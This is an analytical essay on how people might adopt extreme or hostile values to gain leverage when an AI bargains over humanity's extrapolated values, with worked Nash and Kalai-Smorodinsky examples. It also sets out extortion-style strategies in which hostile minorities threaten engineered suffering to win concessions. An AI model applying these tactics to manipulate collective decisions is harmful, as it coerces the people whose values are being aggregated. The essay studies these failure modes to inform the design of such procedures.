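# Adopting Extreme Values to Gain Leverage When an AI Bargains Over Human Values

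## Why bargaining over values gives people a reason to change them

People disagree about what is good, and an AI powerful enough to shape the long-run future would have to act despite this disagreement. Some theorists propose that such an AI should work out what each person would want after long, well-informed reflection, then settle the remaining conflicts through a simulated or computed negotiation. Any procedure of this kind can be called value bargaining. Its outcome depends on what the parties value, and a party willing to accept very little often gets very little. Someone who expected the negotiation might therefore have a reason to become harder to satisfy beforehand. Strategic adoption means taking on a value or commitment because holding it should win a better settlement.

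Almost nobody has written specifically about adopting values to gain bargaining leverage. One literature covers what an AI should do with human values and another covers bargaining, but only a few remarks connect the two, and the argument that joins them is mostly inference.

### Extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B, even though he chose A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Finding it means extrapolating what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. The AI would do this for all of humanity, perhaps starting from a complete readout of each person's brain state,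 and would act on what the results have in common.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a tidier version. The imagined people know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves better than real people do. The AI does what most of them would predictably want in common. For example, it prevents people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everybody would want to avoid that, but it doesn't intervene on pizza toppings because people might never agree about them.

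In the 2004 paper, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A wish gains weight when people back it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and muddled opposition counts for less. Someone seeking an advantage would conclude that they should want things intensely and never waver. But before publishing, Yudkowsky moved these weighting rules from the AI's starting design to a sketch of what a pleasant future might look like, reasoning that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. So the original CEV does not clearly commit to giving intense preferences more weight.

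Nobody has built an AI system that bargains over its users' values in this way. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and suggests that a project might agree on it for a second attempt.

### Where the bargaining comes in

If everyone's extrapolated volition were the same, there would be nothing to bargain about. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect a fair amount of agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes that better knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. Still, Yudkowsky allows that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent.

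Later writers are less hopeful about agreement. Arbital calls it unlikely that all humans carry the same underlying moral questions, so two people might reasonably expect to disagree even after extrapolation. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a 2025 summary from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that present agreement is a poor guide. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people with very different aims can all endorse them. That common ground may disappear once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, and even small differences between those aims could then lead people towards very different futures.

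Letting each person have what they want, as with pizza, works only when granting one person's wish leaves the others no worse off. Many wishes are about the world as a whole, such as how people treat animals, whether anyone may create and own artificial minds, and what becomes of distant galaxies. According to one reply on the Arbital page, such preferences almost always compete, because satisfying any of them uses up resources. There then has to be some method for deciding who gives way.

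The usual candidate for such bargaining is a parliament. Two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposed it in 2009 for a different problem, in which a single person is unsure which moral theory is correct. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to make the idea precise, reproduces Bostrom's description. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support across issues and then vote. They believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a small delegation's votes are always worth trading for. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the drawbacks of a real lottery. A theory with few delegates can give up influence on matters it cares little about in exchange for more influence on the one it cares about most.

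For CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated volitions instead of theories. In Arbital's example, if a small part of the population strongly opposes cruelty to animals and hardly anyone else gets much out of cruelty, the minority should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI. This property is attractive, but a procedure that lets people win by caring more also gives them a reason to care more. Bostrom saw a related danger and wanted to ban blackmail among the delegates, but he had not fully specified what the ban would cover.

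### A bargain in numbers

A parliament with unspecified rules is hard to analyse, and several participants in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* turned to bargaining theory instead. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) also treats compromise between value systems as a bargaining problem, between parties who are uncertain about one another's values.

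The theory uses four concepts. A person's utility function gives each outcome a number. Outcomes the person prefers get higher numbers, and the relative sizes of the gaps reflect which gambles the person would take. The feasible outcomes are those the parties could bring about together. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' utility gains over the disagreement point.

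Suppose Ada and Ben must agree on how to use 100 parcels of land. Ada wants wilderness, Ben wants towns, and each values every extra parcel equally. If they fail to agree, the land stays fenced off and both get nothing. The Nash solution is the split with the largest product of their gains, which is 50–50. That split gives 50 × 50, or 2,500, compared with 2,400 for a 60–40 split and 1,600 for an 80–20 split.

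Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by a thousand would change nothing, because every product would rise a thousandfold and the even split would still have the largest one. So this rule doesn't reward people for simply feeling everything more strongly. But the solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. If failing to agree left Ada with 40 parcels of wilderness and Ben with none, the solution would move to 70–30.

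In the fenced-off land example, suppose that some years before the talks, Ada comes to believe that a future with 60 parcels of wilderness or fewer is worthless, no better than having no deal. Her gain from any larger number is now that number minus 60. The product of her gain and Ben's is 10 × 30 at 70 parcels, 30 × 10 at 90, and 20 × 20 at 80, which is the largest available, so she gets 80 parcels and Ben gets 20. By her old standards she is 30 parcels better off, though the land, Ben and the bargaining rule are unchanged. She would have gotten the same result by owning 60 parcels beforehand.

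The example is artificial and favours Ada, since Ben does nothing about it. But it contains the whole incentive.

### Lying, binding, changing and spreading

Ada could try for those extra parcels in other ways, and discussions of the subject easily run them together.

She could lie, keeping her old values and telling the AI that 60 parcels are worthless to her. This is the best-studied route. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that liars can exploit any bargaining system in some situations, given a few assumptions, mainly that the system never settles on an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Letting the system compute the disagreement point from the parties' stated utilities does not help. One participant in the parliamentary discussion expected every rational delegate to report extreme values, since a delegate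 gets more in return for offering to move from 0 to 1 on an issue than from 0.45 to 1. Another answered that the designers could decree that delegates show their true utilities. That would be unrealistic with human delegates, but it might be feasible for an AI that can read brain states, and lying would then stop working.

Ada could bind herself to accept no fewer than 80 parcels, say by signing a contract that would ruin her if she took less, even though she still thinks 50 much better than none. Ben prefers 20 parcels to nothing, so he gives in. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents who choose only by consequences yield to the commitments they already know about, which gives each of them an incentive to commit before learning what the others have done. But an AI might notice that Ada would be content with 50 and disregard the contract.

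Ada could actually change her values and come to find 60 parcels worthless, which is what strategic adoption means. Her honest report would then match a brain scan, so there would be no deception to detect and no contract to set aside. It is a short inference from the incentive to lie to an incentive to change. If a rule responds only to the values presented to it, a sincere convert gains by holding certain values whatever a successful liar gains by claiming them. Better lie detection would therefore prevent lying about values but not strategic adoption.

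Finally, she could spread her values through recruitment or upbringing, so that more of the people whose values are counted hold them. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* describes an extreme version. A villain learns that a rival team will run CEV in a week, giving every human equal weight. He uploads his mind to a computer and makes a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience in case the AI counts identical copies as one person. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1% of the weight, though nobody has changed their mind about anything. Commenters suggested counting only the people alive at some earlier date, such as the year 2000, and then asked why the groups that had grown fastest in the century before should keep their advantage.

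### When changing one's values would pay

For Ada's conversion to be worth it, six things have to be true at once.

1. She must foresee the bargaining. At present nobody knows whether it will happen, when, or under what rule. The date alone could matter a good deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the full essay behind the summary, points out that Nash bargaining held today might give many people most of what they want cheaply, because their wants for ordinary goods are soon met, while the same bargaining among the very rich would face wants that are much harder to satisfy. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* adds that none of us yet knows what we would prefer after reflection. That ignorance makes it harder to choose a profitable change, though Ada may need to know only that the rule favours people with high minimums.

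2. The rule must reward the value she takes on. The Nash solution rewards a high minimum and ignores uniform intensity. Another rule could do the reverse.

3. The change must be real, or at least credible. Between people, a convincing show may be enough. Facing an AI that reads brain states, Ada has to mean it, and people may not be able to change their values on purpose. Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considered a defensive change of values, in which an agent takes on an extra goal so that extortionists will aim at that one instead of at what it originally cared about. He thought humans might find this hard and that advanced AI systems were more realistic candidates.

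4. The new value must survive extrapolation. The 2004 paper would count only those desires that people would want their volition to include. In one of its examples Fred decides to kill Steve and gives high-minded reasons, but the real cause is hatred, which Fred would disown on reflection, so the decision does not count. A conviction that Ada took up for gain might go the same way. Arbital has a more direct filter for a version of CEV in which the project's contributors can veto the result: the AI deletes any worry the extrapolated people have about passing that check. This would stop them from scheming during the process. It would not obviously touch a belief that Ada adopted decades earlier and now holds for its own sake.

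5. The gain must serve the aims she had before. Ada's new value pointed the same way as her old one, so 80 parcels counted as a success for both. Had she turned into a person who cared about something else entirely, the settlement might suit the new Ada and do nothing for the old one. There is a risk even in the favourable case. If only 55 parcels of wilderness turned out to be possible, the converted Ada would refuse a deal that the old Ada would have taken gladly.

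6. Other people must not cancel the gain by doing the same. Let Ben also come to regard 60 parcels or fewer as worthless. No division of 100 gives both of them more than 60, so the talks fail and the land stays fenced off. By their original values, each has thrown away 50 parcels.

If any one of these conditions fails, people who reason correctly have less incentive to change their values, or none. Others could still adopt more extreme values because they mistakenly believe it would benefit them.

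### How near the literature comes

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper aims, among other things, to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions, meaning who writes the program and whose principles go into it. He imagines a terrorist group building the AI and considers what advice everyone, including the terrorists, would want a rival programmer to follow. Including all of humanity on equal terms is meant to leave little worth fighting for. The argument takes people's values as given and does not address whether equal inclusion might lead them to deliberately change those values. The paper comes closest to this in its final paragraph, where Yudkowsky would like personal choices to count in the extrapolation, but not in any understandable way that would tempt people to manipulate their own extrapolated votes.

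A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 describes a small minority who want others to suffer and who could extract enormous concessions under one choice of disagreement point. The note specifies that they want this "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". A strategically adopted preference fits both descriptions, because it begins as a tactic but is genuine by the time the bargaining starts.

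Forethought comes nearest, warning in its summary that some groups could self-modify, or bind themselves, to produce things other groups regard as bad unless those groups hand over resources. In the full essay's example, Alice cares nothing about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who cares a great deal, makes concessions. Whatever Bob does, the world is probably worse by his values than if Alice had never been involved. Forethought is discussing threats, and Ada threatened nobody, but the mechanism of altering oneself to improve one's bargaining position is the same. The essay does not explore that mechanism further. Forethought says that very little has been written publicly about threats because learning about them can sometimes make them more likely, so people who study them hesitate to publish.

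## How the shape of a person's values sets their share

Ada gained 30 parcels under Nash's rule by adopting a high minimum. Different changes help under other rules, and a change that increases a person's share under one rule can have no effect or reduce it under another. A person's share depends on the shape of their utility function, meaning how steeply it rises, how fast it levels off, and how much of its total rise occurs close to the best outcome.

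### Adding utilities up

The simplest rule is the utilitarian one, which picks the outcome with the largest total utility. Suppose 100 people divide a resource, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, so every doubling of a share adds the same amount. If they all feel equally strongly, each gets 1 percent. Now suppose one of them, Cleo, feels everything ten times as strongly, so her utility is multiplied by ten. The total is largest when a small extra amount of the resource would add the same utility whoever received it. With logarithms, that added utility is proportional to a person's intensity divided by their share, so shares end up proportional to intensity. Cleo gets 10/109 of the resource, about 9 percent, and each of the others gets 1/109.

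Logarithmic utility levels off quickly, which limits how much Cleo can take from the others. If everyone's utility were the square root of their share, shares would be proportional to the square of intensity, and Cleo would get 100/199, just over half. If everyone's utility were linear, so that each extra unit was worth as much as the last, everything would go to whoever felt most strongly. Cleo would get it all even if her preferences were only 1 percent more intense than anyone else's. The linear case may be the relevant one in a rich future, because Forethought expects great wealth to shift people's attention to whichever of their wants level off most slowly.

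In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used an extreme version of Cleo to object to utilitarianism. His "utility monster" gains so much more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it that the theory seems to require sacrificing them all. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers might one day build something like it. A conscious mind running on fast hardware could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which cut human pleasures short, and could copy it quickly and cheaply. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life worth millions of times as much as the best human lives, but pointed out that a large enough population could reach a similar total value.

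Few people could make themselves feel ten times as much as they do now, but someone who expected an AI to add up utilities could pay to create minds that feel that much, and choose what those minds care about. This is an inference from Shulman and Bostrom's argument. The strategy resembles the villain's trillion uploaded copies, but a few very intense minds could be enough.

Strength of preference is harder to inflate than pleasure, because nobody has a unit for it. In the standard theory, multiplying someone's utility function by ten changes none of their choices. So before an AI could add up preferences, it would need a way to put different people's preferences on a common scale.

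### Putting everyone on one scale

One way to put people's values on a common scale is to count each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1, then add up the scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice lead to this rule and no other. Cleo's tenfold intensity no longer gives her an advantage, because the rescaling divides it out.

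Even if everyone's weights must add up to 1, a person can gain influence by concentrating her concern on fewer issues. Suppose seven people must settle ten yes-or-no issues, and the side with more total weight wins each one. Six of them spread their concern evenly, giving each issue a weight of 0.1. The seventh, Ada, puts 0.5 on forests and 0.1 on each of five other issues, and the other six oppose her on everything. She loses the forests by 0.5 to 0.6 and the other five issues by 0.1 to 0.6. If she comes to care only about forests, she wins them by 1 to 0.6. By her old values, she now gets half of what she wanted instead of nothing, and she gave up influence only on issues she would have lost anyway. If she had been winning some of those other issues, she would have lost them by making this change.

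An absolutist gains from this kind of scale in a different way. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) discuss Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. When a murderer comes to her door, she could save her family by lying. The lie spans the absolutist view's entire scale, while a few lives are a minute fraction of the utilitarian scale, so she must tell the truth. This would hold even if her confidence in the absolutist view were 0.000001 percent. The example concerns one person's uncertainty, but the arithmetic is the same when two people hold the two views. Someone who sorts outcomes only into acceptable and unacceptable puts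 their full weight on every choice between the two.

MacAskill and his co-authors tentatively prefer to equalize variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. They argue that a person who is indifferent among all options has no influence on the result, and that people have more say the further their rescaled utilities are from that flat pattern. Giving everyone an equal say then requires equal variance if distance has its ordinary geometric meaning, or the 0-to-1 scale if distance means the largest single departure from the flat pattern. They also show that equal variance gives everyone the same voting power when the measure of power includes the stakes of each vote.

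Equalizing variance weakens an absolutist who condemns many options. If someone finds half of all options unacceptable and treats the rest as equally good, the gap between their two categories is 2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). For a person whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the whole range is about 3.5 standard deviations. On the 0-to-1 scale, the two ranges were equal. But if the absolutist condemns only one option in a hundred, the gap grows to about 10. Equal variance therefore rewards people who are indifferent to nearly everything and passionate about a few rare outcomes, provided they guess correctly which rare outcome will be under consideration.

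Shulman and Bostrom also worry that schemes with equal say for everyone could give a digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, the same weight as a human mind. Powerful parties who could do well on their own might refuse to take part, because they would get no more say than the weak. Bargaining solves this second problem, though Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to "might makes right".

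### Curvature and caution under the Nash solution

The Nash solution does not depend on intensity, as the land example showed, but it does depend on the curvature of each person's utility. Suppose Ada gets a share x of a resource and Ben gets the remaining 1 − x, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Let her utility be x^a and his (1 − x)^b. The product of their gains is largest where its logarithm, a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x), is largest. The slope of that expression is zero when a/x = b/(1 − x), so Ada's share is x = a/(a + b).

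If Ada's utility is the square root of her share (a = 1/2) and Ben's is linear (b = 1), she gets 1/3. If hers becomes linear too, she gets 1/2. Both versions of Ada prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so they rank guaranteed shares in the same order and differ only over gambles. The square-root Ada is risk-averse and values a guaranteed quarter of the resource as much as a coin toss for all of it.

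*Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) builds on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that explains why a cautious bargainer gets a smaller share. Suppose Ada claims half and Ben claims two-thirds. Each can accept the other's offer or hold out and risk ending up with nothing. Ada, who values a share at its square root, would hold out for 1/2 instead of taking 1/3 only if the risk of breakdown were below about 18 percent. Ben, who values a share in proportion to its size, would hold out for 2/3 instead of taking 1/2 at any risk below 25 percent. Ada gives way because she will tolerate less risk than Ben.

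Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version in 1981. As *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem, replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one always leaves the opponent better off. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) also finds that the more risk-averse side ends up with less, in a model where each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the chance of breakdown.

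The 1981 theorem compares people who differ in their attitude to every gamble. Rausser and Simon show that its conclusion no longer holds if the comparison leaves out the small set of gambles that risk breakdown or something nearly as bad. For any bargainer, they construct another who is more cautious about every other gamble but still gets a better deal against every opponent. So Ada can do better under the Nash solution without becoming more willing to gamble in general. She only has to mind failure less, compared with how much she wants a little more than she is being offered.

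Caution can even get someone a larger share if the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied deals that might leave someone worse off than no deal. Suppose Ada and Ben can keep what they have or start a joint project that succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, they have 100 to divide, and if it fails, each loses 20. If both are neutral about risk, the Nash solution gives each of them 50. If Ada comes to weigh losses three times as heavily as equal gains, she needs better terms before she will join, and the Nash solution gives her 70. Roth and Rothblum describe the extra as compensation for the risk. The economist Martin Osborne found a similar reversal in a model of move-by-move bargaining, where someone may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

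Whether it is better to adopt boldness or dread depends on whether reaching an agreement is more dangerous than failing to reach one. If an AI would leave the world roughly as it is without an agreement, and the deals on offer would transform it, dread may be the better choice.

### Faking boldness

When deals are safe, the Nash solution gives people a reason to hide their caution. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) was among the first papers to analyse the game in which each side chooses which utility function to report. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes the result that each side's best report, whatever the other side does, is the least cautious one the rules allow. If the parties are dividing a single good and may report caution or neutrality but not a taste for risk, both report linear utility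 and split the good equally. Square-root Ada gets her half by lying, but she would get the same half without lying if she actually became neutral about risk.

This reassuring result depends on the ban on reporting a taste for risk. Suppose Ada may report x^2, as if each extra parcel were worth more to her than the last. Against a linear Ben she gets 2/3, and with x^9 she gets 9/10. If Ben also reports the ninth power, they each get half, but either could gain by switching to the tenth. There is no best report, because a higher exponent always beats a lower one. Analysts can rule out such reports by assuming that everyone knows people are risk-averse. An AI that reads values directly couldn't do the same if some people really had such values.

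With several goods to divide, people can misreport which goods they want as well as how they feel about risk. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) showed that this reporting game has equilibria (sets of reports that nobody gains by changing alone) in which people get roughly what they would get by trading at market prices with equal budgets and their true preferences. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (1998) found the same outcome among the equilibria when the rule adds up utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, so misreporting by everyone does not always lead to a very bad result.

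But this reassurance is weakest for the matters an AI would most need to settle. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to a public good, something everyone shares and pays for together, as they would share a wilderness or a ban on cruelty. The good outcome then depends on everyone wanting at least some of each thing. If even one of two people would accept none of one thing in exchange for enough of the other, as someone devoted to a single cause likely would, the game can have equilibria that waste resources by both people's true preferences.

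### Measuring people against their best case

The main rival to Nash's rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975. It gives everyone the same fraction of the distance from the disagreement point to the best outcome they could hope for. The scale of a person's values doesn't affect the shares here either, and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's result about caution still holds. But the penalties and rewards for curvature are milder. Against a linear Ben, square-root Ada gets about 38 percent, compared with 33 under the Nash solution, and an Ada with x^2 gets 62 percent instead of 67.

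The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has a weakness of its own, because each person's share depends on how much they value their best case, even if they will never get it. In the example of the 100 parcels, every parcel is worth the same to Ada and to Ben. Suppose Ada comes to value a complete wilderness of all 100 parcels at 200, while still valuing any smaller number at one per parcel. The Nash solution stays at 50–50, because nobody will agree to give her everything. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, 50 parcels is now only a quarter of Ada's best case but half of Ben's, so the rule equalizes the fractions by giving her about 67, which is 17 more than before.

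Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn give another view of the same difference, using a model in which both sides state claims before they bargain. If nobody can revise a claim, claiming too much weakens a person's position, and the parties arrive at the Nash solution. If people can revise freely, a higher claim always raises the payoff, so nobody holds back, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

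### All-or-nothing values and lotteries

Suppose Ada gets nothing from less than 0.9 of the resource and is fully satisfied by 0.9 or more, while Ben's utility is linear. Giving Ada less than 0.9 makes the Nash product zero, and giving her more reduces Ben's gain without increasing hers. The product is therefore largest when she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. If her threshold were 0.99, she would get 0.99.

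All-or-nothing values lose their advantage if the rule may choose a lottery. Suppose Ada is fully satisfied by a share of 0.9 and gets no value from anything less, while Ben's values are linear. Let p be the chance that Ada gets 0.9 and Ben 0.1, with Ben getting everything otherwise. Ada's expected utility is p and Ben's is 0.1p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.9p. Their product, p(1 − 0.9p), is largest when 1 − 1.8p = 0, so the rule sets p to 5/9. Ada's expected share is then 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as she would get with linear values. The product is about 0.28, compared with 0.1 for giving her 0.9 with certainty. Any threshold t above one-half also gives an expected share of one-half, because the chance of getting t is 1/(2t). Someone with a threshold below one-half gets that threshold.

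The same lotteries undo Ada's original gain from deciding that 60 parcels were worthless. The Nash solution now gives each side an even chance of getting all 100 parcels, instead of giving Ada 80. The table shows how many of the 100 parcels Ada can expect under different values when Ben values every parcel equally.

| Ada's values | Nash, certain outcomes | Kalai-Smorodinsky, certain outcomes | Nash, lotteries allowed | Kalai-Smorodinsky, lotteries allowed |
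|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of her share | 33 | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Every parcel worth the same | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Square of her share | 67 | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Nothing up to 60, then every parcel worth the same | 80 | 71 | 50 | 50 |
| A complete wilderness counts double | 50 | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| Only 90 or more will do | 90 | no exact solution | 50 | 47 |

Once lotteries are available, none of the extreme values does better than ordinary linear ones, and under Kalai-Smorodinsky Ada does slightly worse with all-or-nothing values. Caution still reduces her share by as much as before.

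Lotteries help Ben because, when they are available, the Nash solution gives each person at least half the utility they would get from having everything, whatever the other person's values are. Without lotteries, the set of utility pairs the two can reach may have dents, which a person can exploit by adopting extreme values. Lotteries fill in the dents, so the whole set lies under a straight line that touches it at the solution. The solution is the midpoint of the part of that line between the axes, so Ben's best possible outcome cannot be worth more than twice what he gets.

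This remedy is incomplete, partly because the floor is set in Ben's utility and not in parcels. If Ben has a square-root utility, a guaranteed quarter of the resource gives him half of his maximum utility, which is his floor. An Ada with linear utility gets 2/3 of the resource from this cautious Ben, but an Ada who insists on exactly 3/4 is certain to get it, because the remaining quarter meets his floor. Ada can therefore still profit from a threshold if Ben is cautious and she knows how cautious he is.

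The lottery also has to be real, unlike the one that delegates in Bostrom's parliament believe in. If an AI calculated a 5/9 chance for Ada and then carried out the most likely result, she would get her 0.9 every time. But a real draw could give one side the whole long-run future, which many people would find hard to accept. The floor also assumes that failure to agree leaves both parties with nothing, which may not be true if preferences are hostile.

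Values with no upper limit matter less under these bargaining rules than under a rule that maximizes the sum of people's utilities. A person who values each new galaxy as much as the last gets no advantage from the enormous total, because the bargaining rules rescale it. They do gain from still wanting more when others have had enough. If Ben is fully satisfied by 0.1 of the resource and Ada's utility is linear, the Nash solution gives him 0.1 and her 0.9. Ben could get half by becoming insatiable, but he has no reason to, because the extra 0.4 is worth nothing by his original values. Only people whose wants are already hard to satisfy are tempted to adopt more extreme values.

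## Why hostile values can bring the most leverage

So far, Ada has gained parcels by adopting values about the land that made her bolder or harder to satisfy. But a settlement also depends on how much Ben stands to lose if the talks fail. When both value every parcel equally, the Nash solution gives Ada 50 parcels plus half the difference between her fallback and his. When her fallback was 40 parcels and Ben's was zero, she got 70. She would also get 70 if her fallback were zero and failure left Ben 40 parcels worse off than getting nothing.

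A hostile preference is a wish, held for its own sake, for other people to fare badly. It can make a breakdown in bargaining worse for the other side. If Ada wants to see Ben's towns in ruins, and a breakdown would give her the means to ruin them, Ben has to expect that outcome if they fail to agree. He will make concessions to avoid it, and she doesn't have to threaten anybody.

### A lottery that never takes place

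Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how badly this could go in the parliamentary version of CEV. To isolate the problem, he supposes that each person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates vote once on what kind of successor AI to build, and, as in Bostrom's original proposal, they believe that a lottery will decide the vote.

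A few people in this scenario are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic deserving the worst punishment an AI can devise. Without a deal, their delegates will vote for that punishment. The heretics' delegates believe those few votes might win, and they can remove the risk only by offering something the fanatics prefer to a small chance of the worst punishment. Both sides prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to that small chance, so nearly everybody votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

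The lesser punishment can still be terrible. Cederborg only requires that a clever AI could think of something far worse. In his example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years in the worst ways the heretic can comprehend. The maximum punishment can be far worse because the heretic doesn't have to be able to comprehend it. Compared with the maximum punishment, the difference between the lesser punishment and the heretic's favourite future is tiny, so the negotiation treats heretics as nearly indifferent between the two.

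If the fanatics have one vote in a hundred, the heretics will agree to a punishment up to about a hundredth as bad as the maximum. The fanatics will accept a lesser punishment if it satisfies them more than a hundredth as much as the maximum would. With one fanatic in a million, the maximum would have to be about a million times as bad as the lesser punishment for the heretics to accept the same deal.

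The result is perverse because no lottery ever takes place. With 99 percent of the votes, the heretics could have chosen the future they wanted and ignored the fanatics. The false belief in a lottery was meant to give small groups something to trade, but it gives this one the power to terrify everyone else. But Cederborg points out that without the belief, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything it liked to the rest.

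In a variant, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare these converts if they vote to punish the others, and the converts can be sure of escaping the maximum punishment only by accepting.

### One percent against the rest

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note on Arbital, calling it more than enough reason not to start the negotiation from a random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen party decides everything if the parties fail to agree. He supposed that 1 percent of people would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing.

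Give heaven a value of 1 to each of the other 99 percent, an empty future 0 and hell −100. If a random draw decides everything, they have a 99 percent chance of heaven and a 1 percent chance of hell:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would prefer an empty future to that, so they would let the 1 percent have all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky concludes that the minority can "steal the entire future".

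The same calculation gives the size of the hostile minority needed to bring the baseline down to zero. If a fraction f is hostile and hell is H times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline is (1 − f) − fH, which is zero when f = 1/(1 + H). For H = 100, that is 1/101, or slightly under 1 percent. For H = 1,000, it is about one person in a thousand. The calculation assumes that everyone else wants the same heaven. If they disagreed, so that an average draw from among them was worth only half as much to each of them, about one hostile person in 200 would be enough when H = 100.

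Yudkowsky's sum gives the most that the majority would concede, but a bargaining rule might award the minority less. Suppose 99 people want the same heaven, while Ada, the hundredth, wants only wilderness, which is worth nothing to the others. With ordinary values, the lottery baseline is worth 0.99 to each of them and 0.01 to Ada, and the only division of resources that leaves nobody below it gives her exactly 1 percent. Now suppose she values a hell for the others as highly as a universe of wilderness. The others' baseline falls to −0.01, and any division that gives Ada more than 1 percent, even everything, is better for both sides than the lottery.

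If the Nash solution multiplies the gains of all 100 people, Ada's share t is the value that maximizes (1.01 − t)^99 × (t − 0.01), which is 2 percent. She doubles her share but gets far less than everything, because the product includes 99 other people's gains. If the rule treated the 99 as a single party, she would get 51 percent. Her share also grows with the harm she would do. With all 100 people counted separately, she gets 11 percent if hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and everything if it is 10,000 times as bad.

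Ada also benefits from caring about little except the harm. Suppose hell is again 100 times as bad, but she values a universe of wilderness only a fiftieth as much as she values hell. Half of all resources is then worth only as much to her as a 1 percent chance of hell, so any deal has to offer her more than half. The Nash solution gives her slightly over 50 percent.

These shares are inferences from applying Nash's rule to Yudkowsky's example. They support a weaker conclusion than his, that a hostile minority always gains from this baseline, but by an amount that depends on the bargaining rule and how bad the worst outcome is.

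### Whether the threat is large enough to matter

Some readers of Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. Cederborg answered that in any population the AI starts from, the people with the most insatiable and stable determination to hurt others get the most influence, so the advantage of hostile values does not depend on any particular group existing. Rarity reduces their leverage, but the severity of the harm they want can make up for it.

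*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatical movements could shape the far future, gives some evidence on how rare such people are. It includes a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the researchers' standards for careful answers. One question asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only people who agreed, who separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil, and who thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

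These figures come from online samples that do not represent whole countries. The questions were abstract, translation may have changed their meaning, and some participants probably rushed through for the money. Even if only a tenth of the lowest group meant what they said, that would still be 1.1 percent of people, above Yudkowsky's threshold of 1/101.

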